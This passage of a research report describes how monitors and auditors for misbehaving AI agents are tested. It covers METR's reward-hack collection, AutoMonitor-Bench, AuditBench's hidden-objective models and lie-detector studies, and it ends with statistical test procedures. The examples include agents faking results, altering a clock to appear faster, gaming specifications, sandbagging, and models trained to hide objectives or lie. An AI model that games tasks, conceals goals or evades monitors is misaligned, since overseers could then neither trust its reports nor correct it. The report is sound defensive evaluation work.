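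Other researchers have also had trouble collecting natural examples of misbehaviour. In *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), agents doing AI research rarely cheated when their instructions prohibited it, and then only in a few ways, such as making up results. The resulting benchmark has 41 runs with natural hacks and 128 with inserted ones. *When Actions Go Off-Task* (2026) identified 158 natural misaligned actions by computer-use agents, but only a sixth of them were classed as harmful unintended behaviour.

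Runs with planted misbehaviour also leave different traces from runs where the misbehaviour was unprompted. The models that METR told to sabotage their work often mentioned the instruction in their reasoning, so METR had another model edit those mentions out. That model edited the reasoning from every run, so that signs of editing wouldn't identify the sabotage runs. METR still warns that the prompted misbehaviour is often obvious.

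The labels on natural runs are also uncertain. People reviewed 2,690 of METR's runs, and METR presumed that the other 8,229 were benign. It expects to be wrong about roughly 6% of those, or about 490 runs, which is more than twice the number of natural examples in the whole collection.

### AutoMonitor-Bench

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *AutoMonitor-Bench*, dealt with the uncertainty by constructing their cases. The benchmark has 1,505 pairs, each with a bad response and a benign one, and covers three kinds of misbehaviour:

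- Safety and permission violations include harmful answers and insecure code. The researchers took the answers from an older preference dataset and the code from a synthetic dataset with secure and insecure versions of each program.
- Sycophancy and bias cases start from questions with known answers. The researchers added a misleading cue, such as a user who is certain that the answer is D. They kept a case only if the same model answered correctly without the cue and switched to the wrong answer with it.
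- Specification gaming means appearing to complete a task while defeating its purpose. The researchers added temptations, such as a statement that the system trusts the model's own report on whether its tests passed. Two annotators had to agree that the model had gamed the task.

The preference dataset is a weak source of labels here because people may have preferred one harmful answer to a worse one. Some of the monitors' "false alarms" on these questions may therefore be correct.

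The researchers tested 22 language models as monitors, and their miss rates ranged from under 10% to about 70%. Models that missed less tended to raise more false alarms (correlation of −0.54). For each of four monitors, the table compares results when it answered only yes or no with results when it also had to quote evidence.

| Monitor | Missed, yes or no | False alarms, yes or no | Missed, with evidence | False alarms, with evidence |
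|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 36% | 32% | 25% | 50% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 17% | 41% | 13% | 53% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 15% | 36% | 7% | 58% |
| Qwen3-14B | 30% | 39% | 20% | 36% |

Asking for evidence mostly made the monitors more likely to judge behaviour suspicious, though Qwen3-14B improved on both measures. These are old, cheap models, and current ones would probably do better.

The benchmark has equal numbers of bad and benign cases, which also makes the monitors look more useful than they would be in practice. When Gemini answers yes or no, about 70% of its flags on the benchmark are correct. If only 2% of runs were bad and its error rates stayed the same, fewer than 5% of its flags would be correct.

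#### Training on one kind and testing on another

Yang and colleagues also fine-tuned a small monitor, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, on misbehaviour that is easy to construct. Training on insecure code cut its miss rate for insecure code from 59% to zero, with only 3% false alarms. But the monitor then missed 86% of specification gaming in code, up from 49% before training. Training on all 153,581 examples, none of which included specification gaming, left it missing 70%.

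The results for a larger model, Qwen3-8B, suggest that this is not a loss of ability, though miss rates alone make it look like one. The table gives that model's results on specification gaming, with balanced accuracy calculated from the published error rates.

| Training data | Missed in code | False alarms in code | Balanced accuracy in code | Balanced accuracy in questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
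| None | 43% | 47% | 55% | 75% |
| Insecure code | 90% | 1% | 55% | 72% |
| Harmful answers | 44% | 19% | 68% | 82% |
| Sycophantic answers | 15% | 79% | 53% | 83% |

The untrained model was barely better than guessing at recognising specification gaming in code. Training on insecure code made it flag almost nothing, and training on sycophantic answers made it flag nearly everything, but neither much changed its ability to distinguish code that gamed the specification from code that did not. Training on harmful answers did improve that ability, even though the data contained no specification gaming. So training on one kind of misbehaviour can improve detection of another, but a designer has to check misses and false alarms together to know whether it has.

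All of these cases are still constructed. Yang and colleagues prioritised verifiable cases over natural ones because it is often impossible to tell whether a model that failed a task was gaming it or was unable to do it.

### Models with a planted objective

Researchers can also train a model to have a hidden objective and test whether an auditor finds it. Anthropic ran such a test in early 2025, and Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) built a public version of the model from Llama 3.3 70B in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*. This model's hidden objective is to get high scores from the reward models used in RLHF by exploiting their supposed quirks.

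The researchers first trained the model on synthetic documents describing 52 quirks, such as a liking for film recommendations and unnecessary decimal places. They then used DPO to favour answers that exploited more of the quirks. Finally, they trained the model to conceal all this when questioned.

The DPO data left out five quirks, but training on it made the model exploit those quirks more as well. This is good evidence that the model had learned something broader than a list of rewarded habits. Before the concealment training, an automated interrogator could get the model to reveal its objective. Afterwards, the model almost never did, even when the interrogator knew the objective. Having the model write the user's next message, or complete a text about "the assistant", also failed to reveal it.

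One internal feature looked more promising because it became active when the model exploited various quirks. But it also responds to chemistry and other technical text in the original Llama model. The researchers knew what they were looking for, and they didn't test whether the feature would help an auditor who didn't know the secret.

If such an auditor names the objective, the designer has strong evidence that the auditor can find this objective in this model. Three of four human teams identified the objective in Anthropic's original test. Success is much weaker evidence of how the auditor would perform on other models, because the way researchers plant a behaviour affects how easy it is to find.

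Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, measured this effect. They planted 14 behaviours, each in four ways, to make 56 models. An investigator agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model and then made ten guesses at its planted behaviour, and one correct guess counted as success. The agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on models that had learned the behaviour from documents and had the weaker of two kinds of concealment training, and in 22.2% of runs on models that had learned it from example conversations and had the stronger kind.

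A designer's preferred auditing tool would also depend on the choice of test models. A tool that has the model continue many raw texts raised success to 86.6% on the easiest group, but on the hardest group no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

The researchers warn that narrow fine-tuning may leave traces that make planted behaviours easier to find than natural ones. But natural objectives could be easier to find because developers don't normally train a model to hide them. Nobody has enough confirmed natural examples to say which effect is larger.

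### From instructed lies to trained lies

Tests of lie detectors show more clearly how performance changes when the source of the misbehaviour changes. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) compared lies that models told because of a prompt with lies they had learned through fine-tuning.

The labels had to be checked first, because a model fine-tuned to say that the sky is green isn't lying if it has come to believe the claim or only repeats it by reflex. The researchers examined seven existing families of models with planted behaviours and found limited evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be hiding.

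They therefore trained 13 models whose written reasoning states the hidden belief. One model, which believes its user is female, uses feminine forms when it translates the user's sentences into French but denies knowing the user's gender when asked. The table gives median results for three detectors.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies |
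|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on the model's answer | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Probe on its reply to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Classifier using replies to unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

Balanced accuracy fell almost to chance for two of the detectors, but the first probe still ranked lies above honest answers fairly often. Part of its failure therefore came from the threshold, which the researchers had set to flag 1% of ordinary replies. A designer would need some labelled lies of the new kind to choose a better threshold.

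Cooney and colleagues also prompted the original models, without fine-tuning, to hide the user's gender. The answer probe and the unrelated-questions classifier did badly on these models too, so both had trouble detecting this kind of lie even without fine-tuning. The "did you lie?" probe still scored 0.85, so fine-tuning probably caused its lower score on the fine-tuned models.

A language model that read the subject's reasoning scored 0.82 on the trained lies. This score overstates how well the method works, because the researchers had kept only lies whose reasoning revealed the hidden belief, and a model that lied without writing down its reasons would be harder to catch.

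Some skill transfers from synthetic cases to more realistic ones. In *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents*, Storf, Barton-Cooper and colleagues (2026) chose monitor prompts using synthetic agent runs and found that the prompts also worked on agents in real software environments. Further tuning mostly didn't help and sometimes made the monitors worse. However, the test agents misbehaved only because the researchers had given them secret tasks.

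METR's collection offers a more direct test on natural cases. The best monitor, a prompted GPT-5, caught 87% of reward hacks at a false-alarm rate of 5%. However, METR found those hacks partly through keywords and strange scores, so the collection probably lacks subtler ones. Monitors could also miss obvious hacks. One agent altered the clock so that its program appeared to run 1,000 times faster, and a monitor based on o4-mini gave the run a suspicion score of 0.

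### A test procedure

A designer should first hold out whole kinds of behaviour. If a monitor trains on cases of deleted tests and hard-coded answers, the designer might evaluate it on cases of disabled logs and altered clocks. Holding out random cases of test deletion would mainly measure whether the monitor had learned to recognise test deletion. The observer's five tests followed this principle.

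*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) uses a similar design for lie detection. It trains probes on instructed lies and tests them on up to three other kinds, such as claiming not to know something when the user has stated a harmful purpose. Given the AuditBench results, the designer should also hold out at least one method of planting the behaviour. *RH-Detect* (2026) puts material from eleven public reward-hacking datasets into one format, which makes it easier to hold out a whole source of data.

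The test also needs natural positives that several people have confirmed independently, without seeing the monitor's score. Some must come from random samples of runs the monitor didn't flag.

Suppose a monitor flags 300 of 10,000 runs, and reviewers confirm 150 of them. The reviewers then read 500 random runs from the other 9,700 and find two more cases. The best estimate is that the monitor missed about 39 cases and caught 79%. But two cases in 500 are compatible with about 11 to 140 misses, so the true catch rate could plausibly be from 52% to 93%. Reviewers could narrow that range by reading more unflagged runs, but not by confirming more of the flagged ones.

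The designer should repeat the test whenever the subject model changes, using new runs from the new model. Old transcripts can't show whether its behaviour has become harder to recognise, as happened when the agent trained by Jiang and colleagues stopped writing telltale comments. Rerunning the monitor on known honest work is an easy first check. It shows whether the old threshold now produces more false alarms, but it can't reveal new misses.

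#### Reporting intervals

Natural test sets are usually small, so a catch rate needs an interval. If a monitor catches 36 of 40 cases, its observed catch rate $\hat p$ is 90%. The Wilson interval, a standard method for proportions, is

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

where $n$ is the number of cases and $z$ is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With $\hat p = 0.9$ and $n = 40$, this gives $0.865 \pm 0.095$, or roughly 77% to 96%. The monitor might miss one case in 25 or nearly one in four. Catching 360 of 400 would narrow the interval to between 87% and 93%.

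Small test sets also make it hard to choose between monitors. Suppose a second monitor catches 32 of the same 40 cases, and the first catches those 32 and four more. Even if the two monitors were equally good, there would be a one-in-eight chance that the same monitor caught all four cases on which they disagreed.

The formula assumes that the cases are independent. Forty hacks from three tasks are much weaker evidence than forty from different tasks, because every hack on one task may be equally easy for the monitor to catch. Counting individual actions would exaggerate the evidence even more, since a single run in *Aligning Autoresearch* contains up to 383 hacking commands. Designers can allow for dependence between cases by resampling whole tasks when they calculate the interval.

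### What people still have to judge

People supply the correctness labels for natural cases. To decide whether a coding agent wrongly deleted a test, a reviewer needs the original files, the user's instructions and a way to rerun the program.

Reviewers will sometimes disagree, and dropping the disputed cases makes a monitor look better if it is less accurate on them. Suppose all reviewers agreed on the 40 cases above, and the monitor flags only four of another ten that they disputed. Its catch rate is 90% without the disputed cases and 80% if they all count as misbehaviour. A designer should report both figures and keep the disputed runs, since better evidence may settle some of them later.

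Human review is least reliable for sandbagging. METR points out that a capable model could imitate a weaker one, leaving nothing suspicious in any single transcript. If several reviewers read the same run of this kind and call it honest, their agreement shows only that it looks honest. Comparing the model's results across many tasks might reveal a pattern.
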